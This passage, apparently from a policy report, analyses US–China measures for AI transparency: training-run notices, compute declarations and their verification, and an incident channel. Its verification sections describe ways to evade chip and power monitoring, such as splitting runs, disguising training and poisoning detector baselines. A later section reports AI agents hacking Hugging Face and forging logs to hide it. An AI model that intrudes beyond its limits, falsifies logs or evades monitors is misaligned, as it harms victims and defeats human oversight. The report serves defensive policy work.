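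Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's training run fell below even the European threshold, so it would not have triggered any of these rules. It estimates that GPT-5's run fell between the European threshold and the American ones. If these estimates are right, a 2024 agreement between the two governments to announce every run above 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered either model.

This is partly because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP when the American order appeared in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, roughly what DeepSeek used to train R1. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models. Lowering it every year would help, but would also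 bring in many smaller developers and models that nobody worries about.

Developers also do more of their work after the main run. They first train a model on a great deal of text, then improve it through reinforcement learning. Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier and introduced as its largest model. OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model faster by doing more reinforcement learning than by enlarging the first stage. If Beijing had received notices of both runs, it might have worried more about GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model.

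Epoch expected this to be temporary. Once developers use as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the first stage of training, they need more in total to keep improving, so the computing used to train the biggest models should start growing again. That is a reason to count both stages, as the European and Californian rules do. But the total leaves out failed attempts and small experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 by Epoch's estimate. A company could learn how to build a much better model without passing the threshold.

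A model can improve without more training. It often solves a problem better when it spends longer on it, and a company can run thousands of copies together. With more chips to run on, a model could become much more useful for hacking or research while the computation used to train it stayed the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that run size is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that international rules may later need to focus on refinement and use. Refinement and use are harder to cover in a notice because they are continuous, with no obvious start or end.

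Run size still gives some indication of capability when developers use similar methods, and a run ten times larger than any before it would be worth knowing about. The two governments could set the threshold for notices relative to the largest recent runs, so that it rose as runs grew. That would keep the number of notices manageable, though it would miss a small developer with a better method.

### Would a notice calm anyone?

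A notice reduces fear of surprise only if the recipient believes that all large runs are being announced. Announcing one run doesn't rule out others, just as proof that a rival has at least ten missiles doesn't rule out many more. The most reassuring message might be a routine report every three months that no run above an agreed size is under way. In the nuclear model described earlier, a reliable report like this stops suspicion from building up during silence. But the recipient would need some way to check it, because a government hiding a run would send the same report.

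Even a complete list of large training runs would reveal little about particular dangers. Beijing would have learned from a notice of the Mythos run to expect a strong model, but not what kind of threat to prepare for.

Notices of large training runs carry a small risk of helping a competitor catch up. A run's size in FLOP reveals no code or data, but China would learn more from exact figures than the United States would, since US models are more often closed and their training compute is harder to estimate. If OpenAI had announced before GPT-5's release that its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Chinese developers could have inferred that OpenAI was getting better results from reinforcement learning than from larger runs. That might have saved a competitor an expensive mistake. Reporting sizes in wide bands would usually hide the difference, unless the two models fell in different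 bands.

How much a notice reveals depends mostly on when it is sent. One sent after the main run that gave only a size band would reveal less than satellites already show about the largest data centres. It would also be less useful, since officials could read about many of the models in the press soon afterwards. On balance, the notice most likely to help would be a confidential quarterly message between governments, listing the runs finished since the last message by developer and size band. It would give each side a little warning and a reason to ask questions without showing anyone when to strike. It could not prove how strong either country's AI was, so officials would mislead their leaders if they presented it as a measure of strength.

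Even accurate notices are not always calming. Based on the race models, two hostile countries might each feel less free to take precautions if a notice showed that they were training AI models of about the same size.

### How notices would fail

Splitting a run is the easiest way to avoid sending a notice. A developer that wanted to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP could train to 9 × 10²⁵, save the weights and call the next stage a separate run. It could also spread the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work together on one large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. They think developers would do this mainly if large runs were forbidden. A notice requirement doesn't forbid them, so developers would have less reason to hide a run, but a government that wanted to surprise its rival would still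 have one. Counting all the compute that went into the final model would stop developers from avoiding notice by calling each stage a separate run.

Outsiders would usually detect a split training run only after the model's release, by estimating its compute and finding more than the notices had listed. That check works better on open-weight models, which Chinese developers release more often, so Washington could catch a Chinese developer more easily than Beijing could catch an American one. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective at finding violations, but an employee who exposed a run to a foreign government would take a great risk, particularly in China.

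Late notice of a missile test has already caused trouble. On 6 July 2026 China fired a ballistic missile from a submarine into the Pacific. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reported an American official's complaint that Beijing had given only a few hours' warning and too little detail. In August another American official told a conference in Geneva that the countries China informed had received "only two hours' notice at best", according to Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). Gokce's *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (2026) reported that the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice and said such arrangements do not constrain anyone's military development.

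Chinese officials answered that their notice had been a gesture of goodwill. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026) quotes their objection that the Americans were applying the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on missiles that China has never joined. Because the two countries had not agreed on a deadline, each could claim to be in the right. Chinese officials may have concluded that giving notice voluntarily earns little thanks and gives critics something to judge.

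A training-run notice would therefore need a deadline tied to an event both sides define the same way, such as the end of the main run. Even then, the recipient could not see when the run ended. It would discover that a notice was late only if the company later published the dates, an employee revealed them, or the model came out so soon after the notice that the run must have ended long before it.

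A large run that produced a disappointing model would cause a false alarm. Officials who had warned their leaders about the run's size might already have asked for more money, and budgets are rarely cut because a threat proves smaller than expected. If the model never appeared, they could not tell whether the run had failed or the other side was hiding a success. The Chinese–Russian agreement addresses this problem with a second message after each launch. A similar message for AI could state whether the developer had finished the model, abandoned it or kept it for internal use. Companies would dislike admitting failure, though, and a government might have its own reasons not to confirm that a model was in use.

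The most damaging failure would be for the recipient to take a notice as a challenge. A minister in Beijing could take a notice that an American company was starting the largest run in history as evidence that China must start a larger one, whatever the sender intended. Officials in Washington could likewise cite a Chinese notice to argue for tighter chip controls. Signs of this failure would include a new public target for run size, a budget request that cited the notice, or a reply announcing a bigger run. The two governments could reduce the risk by sending confidential notices on fixed dates, so that no single run had its own announcement. If the run sizes in the replies kept rising anyway, they would do better to stop exchanging sizes and keep the channel for questions.

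## Declarations of computing power

To check a notice of a training run, a country needs to know roughly how many chips the sender has, and declarations of computing power would provide that number. In an ownership declaration, a country reports how many AI chips it has and where they are. In a use declaration, it reports what it has used them for. The ownership declaration for a data centre might give its address and a count of 100,000 chips, and the use declaration might list one training run of a certain size and the hours the chips were used to answer customers' questions.

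*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank RAND, offers a detailed plan for checking both. Organisations that control thousands of advanced chips would declare the chips and everything the chips had worked on, including model weights, training code, training data and records of what customers asked. No company would hand all that to a rival government, so the plan relies on computers that both governments trust. These would examine the material and report little more than whether it complied with the agreed rules.

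### What a count of chips shows

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the 40% of rated speed assumed earlier, over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the site can do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, they would do only 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival who believes the declaration therefore knows that this site did not complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in those 90 days.

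The declaration does not show how the chips were used. They could have done one run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 70 runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, or no training at all. The chip count also does not measure the quality of the developer's methods, which matter more each year as the compute needed for a given result falls. Small errors in the assumptions can change the estimate of total compute substantially. If the operator got 50% of the rated speed instead of 40%, the site did another 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-5's entire estimated training run.

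National totals give looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. If China's chips all matched those in the example, they could do about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about fifty times the estimate for GPT-5. China could not use them all to train one model, because they have many owners and are spread across many places. But an accurate total would not rule out a Chinese model trained with far more compute than any released so far. Regular declarations would be more informative than a single one, because they would reveal a sudden increase in chips months before the resulting models appeared.

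### Whether China could afford to declare

Baker and colleagues judge ownership declarations much less sensitive than use declarations. A use declaration contains a laboratory's core property, its weights and algorithms, whereas a list of data centres doesn't help a competitor build anything. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the list to choose military targets, but reply that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar distinction in its 2025 study of AI verification. It thinks a checking scheme might be reasonable for information like road traffic patterns but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

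This seems right for a country that can buy all the chips it wants, but China can't, and the United States, which restricts its supply, would read the declaration. As discussed above, either a low or a high total would help Americans who want tighter controls. The details would reveal more than the total. Entries for Nvidia chips that Washington never licensed for sale would be evidence of smuggling, and purchase dates could point to the dealers involved. Entries for Chinese-made chips would show how much China's own factories produce. Beijing would be tempted to leave out the smuggled chips, which are probably the ones Washington most wants to count.

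The damage from a declaration depends on how close the truth is to existing estimates. If China declared about 1.12 million chips, American officials would learn little. They would probably disbelieve a much lower figure, and a much higher one would cause an uproar in Congress. Nuclear bases are also an imperfect comparison because the superpowers could replace what they lost, while China would struggle to replace advanced chips.

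The order of sensitivity may even be reversed for China. Its developers already publish many of their weights, so they would lose less than American firms by explaining how they trained a released model. American firms guard their weights, but satellites and company announcements already show where many of their largest data centres are. China might therefore prefer to disclose its training methods, and the United States its computing power. But China could not give a full account of its compute use without revealing its chip total. It could instead make a narrower claim about one site or one training run, which Baker and colleagues think would take less checking.

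The United States might also offer to loosen export controls in exchange for declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace bans on whole countries with restrictions on particular uses, and American companies could sell more. China would then gain access to more chips by declaring them. An agreement could begin with newly sold chips, so that Beijing would not have to explain how it got the old ones. But American officials might see no reason to offer this. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States may not need international agreements, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and security keep it ahead. They add that the controls make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. Fewer governments would therefore need to take part, but the controls also give China, the most important one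 besides the United States, a reason to refuse.

### Finding the chips

Satellite images show only what a data centre's owner could not have hidden, and they are best for detecting large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-class chips. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building with the same floor area. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

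Electricity records can reveal a building that draws a large, steady load day and night, but that building could be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data center. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the other country's utilities to share their records, which would cover far more than AI.

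Sales records are the best evidence of total computing power because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory they need. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but it found which buildings hold the chips for only 15% of the total. Sales records show who bought a chip, but the chip might have moved since. Records of Chinese-made chips would have to come from factories that answer to the Chinese government.

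Inspections are the only way to confirm a count directly. Scher and Thiergart say they could start immediately if governments allowed inspectors in. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. Checking a random sample of the listed chips would expose missing ones, but not chips that were never listed. Inspectors would also see the building, its staff and perhaps its customers' business.

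A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This method needs no site visits and reveals only the chip's general location. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send valid replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably requires chips with better security than today's.

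### Checking what the chips did

A government could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so someone with the data and code can start from one copy, train for a while and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 stretches and misdescribed a tenth of them, repeating 30 stretches at random would catch at least one false description about 96% of the time. For the 100,000-chip site above, that 3% sample would keep 3,000 comparable chips busy for the same 90 days. Because those chips would hold the developer's secrets, they would have to sit in a secure building that both governments trusted. Developers might also find ways to fake records that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

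Inspectors can check declared work by repeating it, but to find undeclared work they have to estimate how much computing the chips could have done in total and subtract the declared work they have confirmed. If the site's capacity was 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the confirmed work came to 2.5 × 10²⁶, the remaining 6 × 10²⁵ might be idle time, or it might be a hidden model trained with about as much computing as GPT-5.

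Measuring electricity could narrow that gap, and several studies tried it in the autumn of 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but taught a detector only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

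These results would be hard to reproduce in a real data centre. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held across 100,000 chips with a sensor on each, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The operator can also spoil the detector by including training in the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson found that when training made up only 5% of those recordings, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a problem.

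A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how thousands of chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, making the building's power use rise and fall. In simulations, its detection method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false alarm rate. An operator could hide the rhythm by varying the work in each step, but in small tests this took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as much compute to reach the same result. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs hidden this way. The evidence comes entirely from simulated data centres, and other computing with a similar rhythm would also trigger detection. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on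 how much hidden computing a given power record allows, which is closer to what accounting for compute requires.

Network monitoring means copying some of the data that passes between chips and comparing it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues say the strongest version would require redesigning the hardware that connects chips, because some of that hardware comes in the same package as the chips. Devices further from the chips are easier to add but capture less data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a gateway that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The traffic can include models and customers' data, so a compromised monitor would be very useful for spying.

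Finally, the chips could keep signed records of their work. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced such features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run tests without exposing either side's secrets. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing versions would stop a determined government. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. If a similar flaw affected 4 million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

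Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone opens it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how these processors could combine detailed records into a general statement about the work without revealing the code or data. A developer might still hide extra computing inside what it claims is training data. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals who distrust each other's designs could each supply a processor and require the two to agree. They also suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device, so they would combine the testing with other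 safeguards.

### How long the checks would take to build

| Check | What it can prove | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | A large data centre exists | Nothing new | In use, reliable above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Power and cooling records | A building has a large, steady load | Other electricity customers | Partly in use, but needs the utilities' help (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
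| Chip sales records | Who bought how many | Purchases and suppliers | In use, with large gaps (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Inspections | Listed chips are where the owner says | Buildings, staff, other customers | Ready if governments allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Rerunning samples | A declared run happened as described | Weights, code and data, if security fails | Needs shared secure computers and better defences against fakes (Baker and colleagues) |
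| Power sensors | Whether chips are training, and perhaps how much | When a run starts and stops | Tests on single chips and in simulation (Kimpson) |
| Network monitoring | Traffic matches the declared work | Possibly everything | Designs only for the strongest versions (Baker and colleagues) |
| Chips that record their own work | Which code and data produced a result | Little, unless someone breaks the security | Limited versions exist and are probably breakable (Baker and colleagues) |

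Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organise their estimates around three goals: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a test was carried out on the real model. They conclude that the vast majority of methods need years of research. The main exception is physical access, which can often substitute for missing technology. They think one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie believe a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but very high confidence would take longer.

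Baker and colleagues group the methods into six largely independent layers, any one of which could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement. Three are technical: security features in chips, network monitoring and physical sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. They treat satellites and inspections only as supplements, because a government could evade them. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so hiding a large project would require many people to keep quiet. But a government could choose a small, closely watched team, and AI may soon do more of the work.

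The technical layers will probably remain easy to evade until research advances, and as of early 2025 most of the problems on the RAND list had received little or no work. The 2024 FlexHEG grants that Baker and colleagues mention totaled $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100s. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raised false alarms. By November, both of Kimpson's studies had measured this, so progress can be quick when someone works on a problem. But a test on one chip is far from a system that both Beijing and Washington would trust.

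### What declarations do to each fear

Declarations of chip ownership address fear of surprise more directly than notices do, because a complete count limits what the other side could have built in secret. This limit is more useful to Washington than to Beijing. American officials would learn the maximum size of China's hidden projects. Chinese officials would learn that American firms have several times as many chips, which most of them already believe, and could carry out training runs of almost any size. As with the missile gap, the truth might reassure the stronger side and give the weaker side another reason to build. An official American count, once reported in China, could also become a target for Chinese planners.

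A count of chips gives the other side almost no help in catching up technically, but a declaration of how the chips are used could give it the model weights and code if the security around them failed. That is a good reason not to begin with a use declaration. Even if the weights and code stayed secure, a saboteur who obtained the inspectors' power readings could tell when a large run had begun.

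The ownership declaration that would expose the least would be confidential and give national totals in wide bands by type of chip. Governments could name the sites above 10 megawatts, since satellites can already find most of them, and leave out smaller ones until inspections were possible. They could update the totals every six months without tying them to particular training runs. China would still find this hard to accept while export controls lasted. Washington could make it easier by promising not to use the declared numbers to prosecute dealers or set new restrictions, but Beijing would have to consider whether a later administration would keep that promise.

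### How declarations would fail

Declarations fail most obviously when a government hides a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government concealed its sites, nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Ten thousand chips, used as in the earlier example, could do 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for nearly eight runs like DeepSeek-R1's. Chips missing from the sales records, unexplained cooling equipment or a contractor who talked might reveal a hidden site. Satellites could not photograph an underwater site, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one, and any of them might disclose it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) studies whether heat, sound or underwater cameras could find such a site.

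Declarations can miss rented clusters even if everyone reports honestly. If a Chinese company rents chips in a third country, neither China nor the United States would list them, because China does not own them and the United States does not host them. Requiring companies to declare all the computing power they control, wherever it is, would close this gap in principle, and cloud providers' billing records could expose omissions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such records the most immediately available form of monitoring, but the host country would have to take part.

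Smuggled chips would show up as mismatches between manufacturers' sales records and inspectors' findings. A chip recorded as sold to a buyer in one country might be found in another, or not found at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, also proposes that national leaders promote reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, and that governments run sting operations against the black market. Both would be hard inside China without Beijing's help. Washington would more likely learn of the smuggling from the sellers' side, as it does now.

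Small, scattered sites are the hardest to find. A thousand chips could match R1's training run in about 116 days, and a site of that size looks like an ordinary commercial building. The draft treaty would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, too few for a satellite to detect, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. If the scattered chips are in commercial data centres, each operator could look for training on its own machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a way to do this with measurements that Nvidia chips already collect, including when operators try to disguise the training. Kimpson reports that detection from such measurements stayed high against most disguises but fell to 43% against one.

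Discrepancies could arise without cheating, because chips break, sit in warehouses and change hands, and companies lose track of some of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that finds a discrepancy should first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a pause or impose a penalty. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how large a discrepancy has to be to matter. Even an error of 1% in China's estimated total is about 11,000 chips, enough to train more than eight models like R1 every three months.

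## Incident warnings, test results and shared safety methods

In 2026, the United States and China discussed warnings about AI incidents and ways of testing models. Experts in both countries would like them to share safety methods as well. The two governments have not tried to negotiate over chip counts. Sharing most of this safety information would reveal less than declaring computing power, though test results can reveal a lot.

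### What the two governments have agreed

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a regional department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and the Asia Society attributes its end mainly to how it was staffed.

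Two years passed without another round of talks before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart an official dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found the gap remarkable, given how fast AI had developed and how many incidents had involved the most advanced systems. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that practical cooperation can continue alongside competition.

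On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that their countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* also quotes him as wanting "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

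Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments announced this in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither text defines an incident. Chinese negotiators said they had very little time and left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post about the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television.

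Bessent gave his own expectations in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. A day later Bessent announced a further understanding, that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the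 same interview he also described it as a rule for "major military actions", a much narrower promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. The Lima sentence about nuclear weapons therefore seems to be the only military understanding about AI that both governments have put in writing.

The United States and China scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Ten days before that, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

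### When a warning should go out

A series of accidents involving AI agents in 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments a reason to want a channel between them. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision. In the spring, agents from OpenAI took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In July, nearly 700 of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. Chen (2026) describes both cases in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, and similar reports about other laboratories followed.

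None of the victims named in these reports was Chinese. If one had been a ministry in Beijing, it would have found an intruder from America and false logs in its network, and would have had no agreed way to ask about them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A duty to warn would not have been enough, because OpenAI did not know at first that the agents were its own. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings. A country that finds an intruder should be able to ask whether the other side recognises it and get a reply within a fixed number of hours, even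 if the other side can only say that it is still checking.

Deciding what should trigger a warning is harder. A rule based on damage inside the other country would not have required a message to Beijing in any of the cases above. A rule covering every escape from a test environment might produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them. A workable rule might require a warning when an AI system has exceeded the limits its developer set and has either reached a computer in the other country or is still running where the developer cannot stop it. Under that rule, Washington's duty to warn Beijing about the Hugging Face swarm would have begun when OpenAI recognised the agents and ended when it had contained them.

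A rule about effects that may cross a border has a precedent in nuclear safety. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident's nature, time and location if its radiation may significantly affect another country. The United States and China both belong to it. But radiation can be recognized once detected, while an escaped AI agent may look just like a human hacker, so a government would have a better chance of keeping an escape secret.

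Proposals differ on what else belongs in the channel. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would include malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups, and unintended cross-border effects. It would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere, which makes sense once everybody knows who was responsible. But a warning is most useful in the first hours, when nobody knows, so the channel should accept any unexplained intrusion and pass it on later if it turns out to be espionage.

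### Who sends it, and what it contains

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The country that owned the weapon also promised to do everything it could to make it harmless. An AI warning could follow the same pattern. It would say when the incident began, what kinds of systems it affected, whether it was still going on, what the sender had done to stop it, and when the next message would come. It would also include technical signs, such as network addresses and account names, that defenders could use to recognise and block the AI agents involved.

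The warning can leave out the model's test scores and training details, because a defender does not need them. It should also leave out how the agents escaped until the developer has fixed the security gap.

Developers usually know about an incident before their governments do, so they could probably warn each other faster than governments could. Chen reports that Washington floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Some American developers already do something similar through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to NIST's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*. But no company can assure Beijing that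 the American government did not order an intrusion, which is what Beijing would most want to know. The warning should therefore come from the government, with the company's engineers available to answer technical questions.

A government can share only the incidents it knows about, so domestic reporting has to come first. US states have moved ahead of the federal government. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state officials, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. California's definition might not cover the Hugging Face case, because its loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, though its category for models that deceive their developers might apply. The code of practice accompanying the European law allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. China's internet regulator has required network operators to report serious incidents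 within hours since November 2025, but that rule covers harm to an operator's own network, so a laboratory whose agents harmed someone else's might not think it applied.

None of these deadlines suits a channel meant to stop people from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the two governments agreed to warn each other within a day while American developers had 15 days to report, Washington would break its promise without knowing it, and Beijing would have reason to suspect bad faith. Each government could start by requiring its largest developers to call a duty officer within hours of recognising an escape and file the full report later.

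Fear of blame will discourage reports at home and abroad. European officials have responded by stating that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Washington and Beijing could include the same statement in every warning, but it would not bind newspapers or legislators. If either government began quoting the other's warnings in speeches or citing them as grounds for sanctions, the warnings would soon become late and vague.

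### Keeping the line open

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would direct subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity staff. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They think such bodies last when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something useful.

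The maritime agreement has lasted, but it has not kept the two sides talking when relations were worst. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have tended to treat good relations as a condition for military talks, while American officials see the talks as a safeguard for when relations are bad.

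An AI channel could go silent in the same way. Because it is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could also stop it, although Bessent and He have good reasons to keep talking. Logogram suggests keeping the line "operationally warm" through regular exchanges outside emergencies. If one side's duty officers then stopped answering the weekly test message, the other side would know the line was unreliable before needing it.

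Chinese and American writers disagree about how binding the channel should be. Logogram wants it to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Yuyuan Tantian says an oral understanding is not enough and wants rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens when a side does not report. It argues that without reports, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. Yuyuan Tantian would also include more countries, since the consequences fall on everyone, whereas Logogram prefers two parties to keep coordination simple.

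The Chinese position on obligations seems stronger, because a voluntary channel gives a government no reason to send an embarrassing warning. But penalties would be hard to enforce, and each side would define incidents narrowly to avoid them. The two governments could instead agree that an unanswered question or a late warning automatically leads to a meeting, where the side responsible has to explain the silence or delay.

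American specialists expect little from the talks at first. Samm Sacks of New America told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side worries about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Beijing also doubts American motives. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed calls from American technology leaders to slow development as "fear-mongering", and a blog affiliated with state media insisted that any limits apply equally to both countries' models. But China's internet regulator has also warned about extreme risks of losing control of AI, so the disagreement is more about who would have to slow down than about whether the danger exists.

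### Exchanging test results

The two sides could give each other scores, explain how they test, or test a model together.

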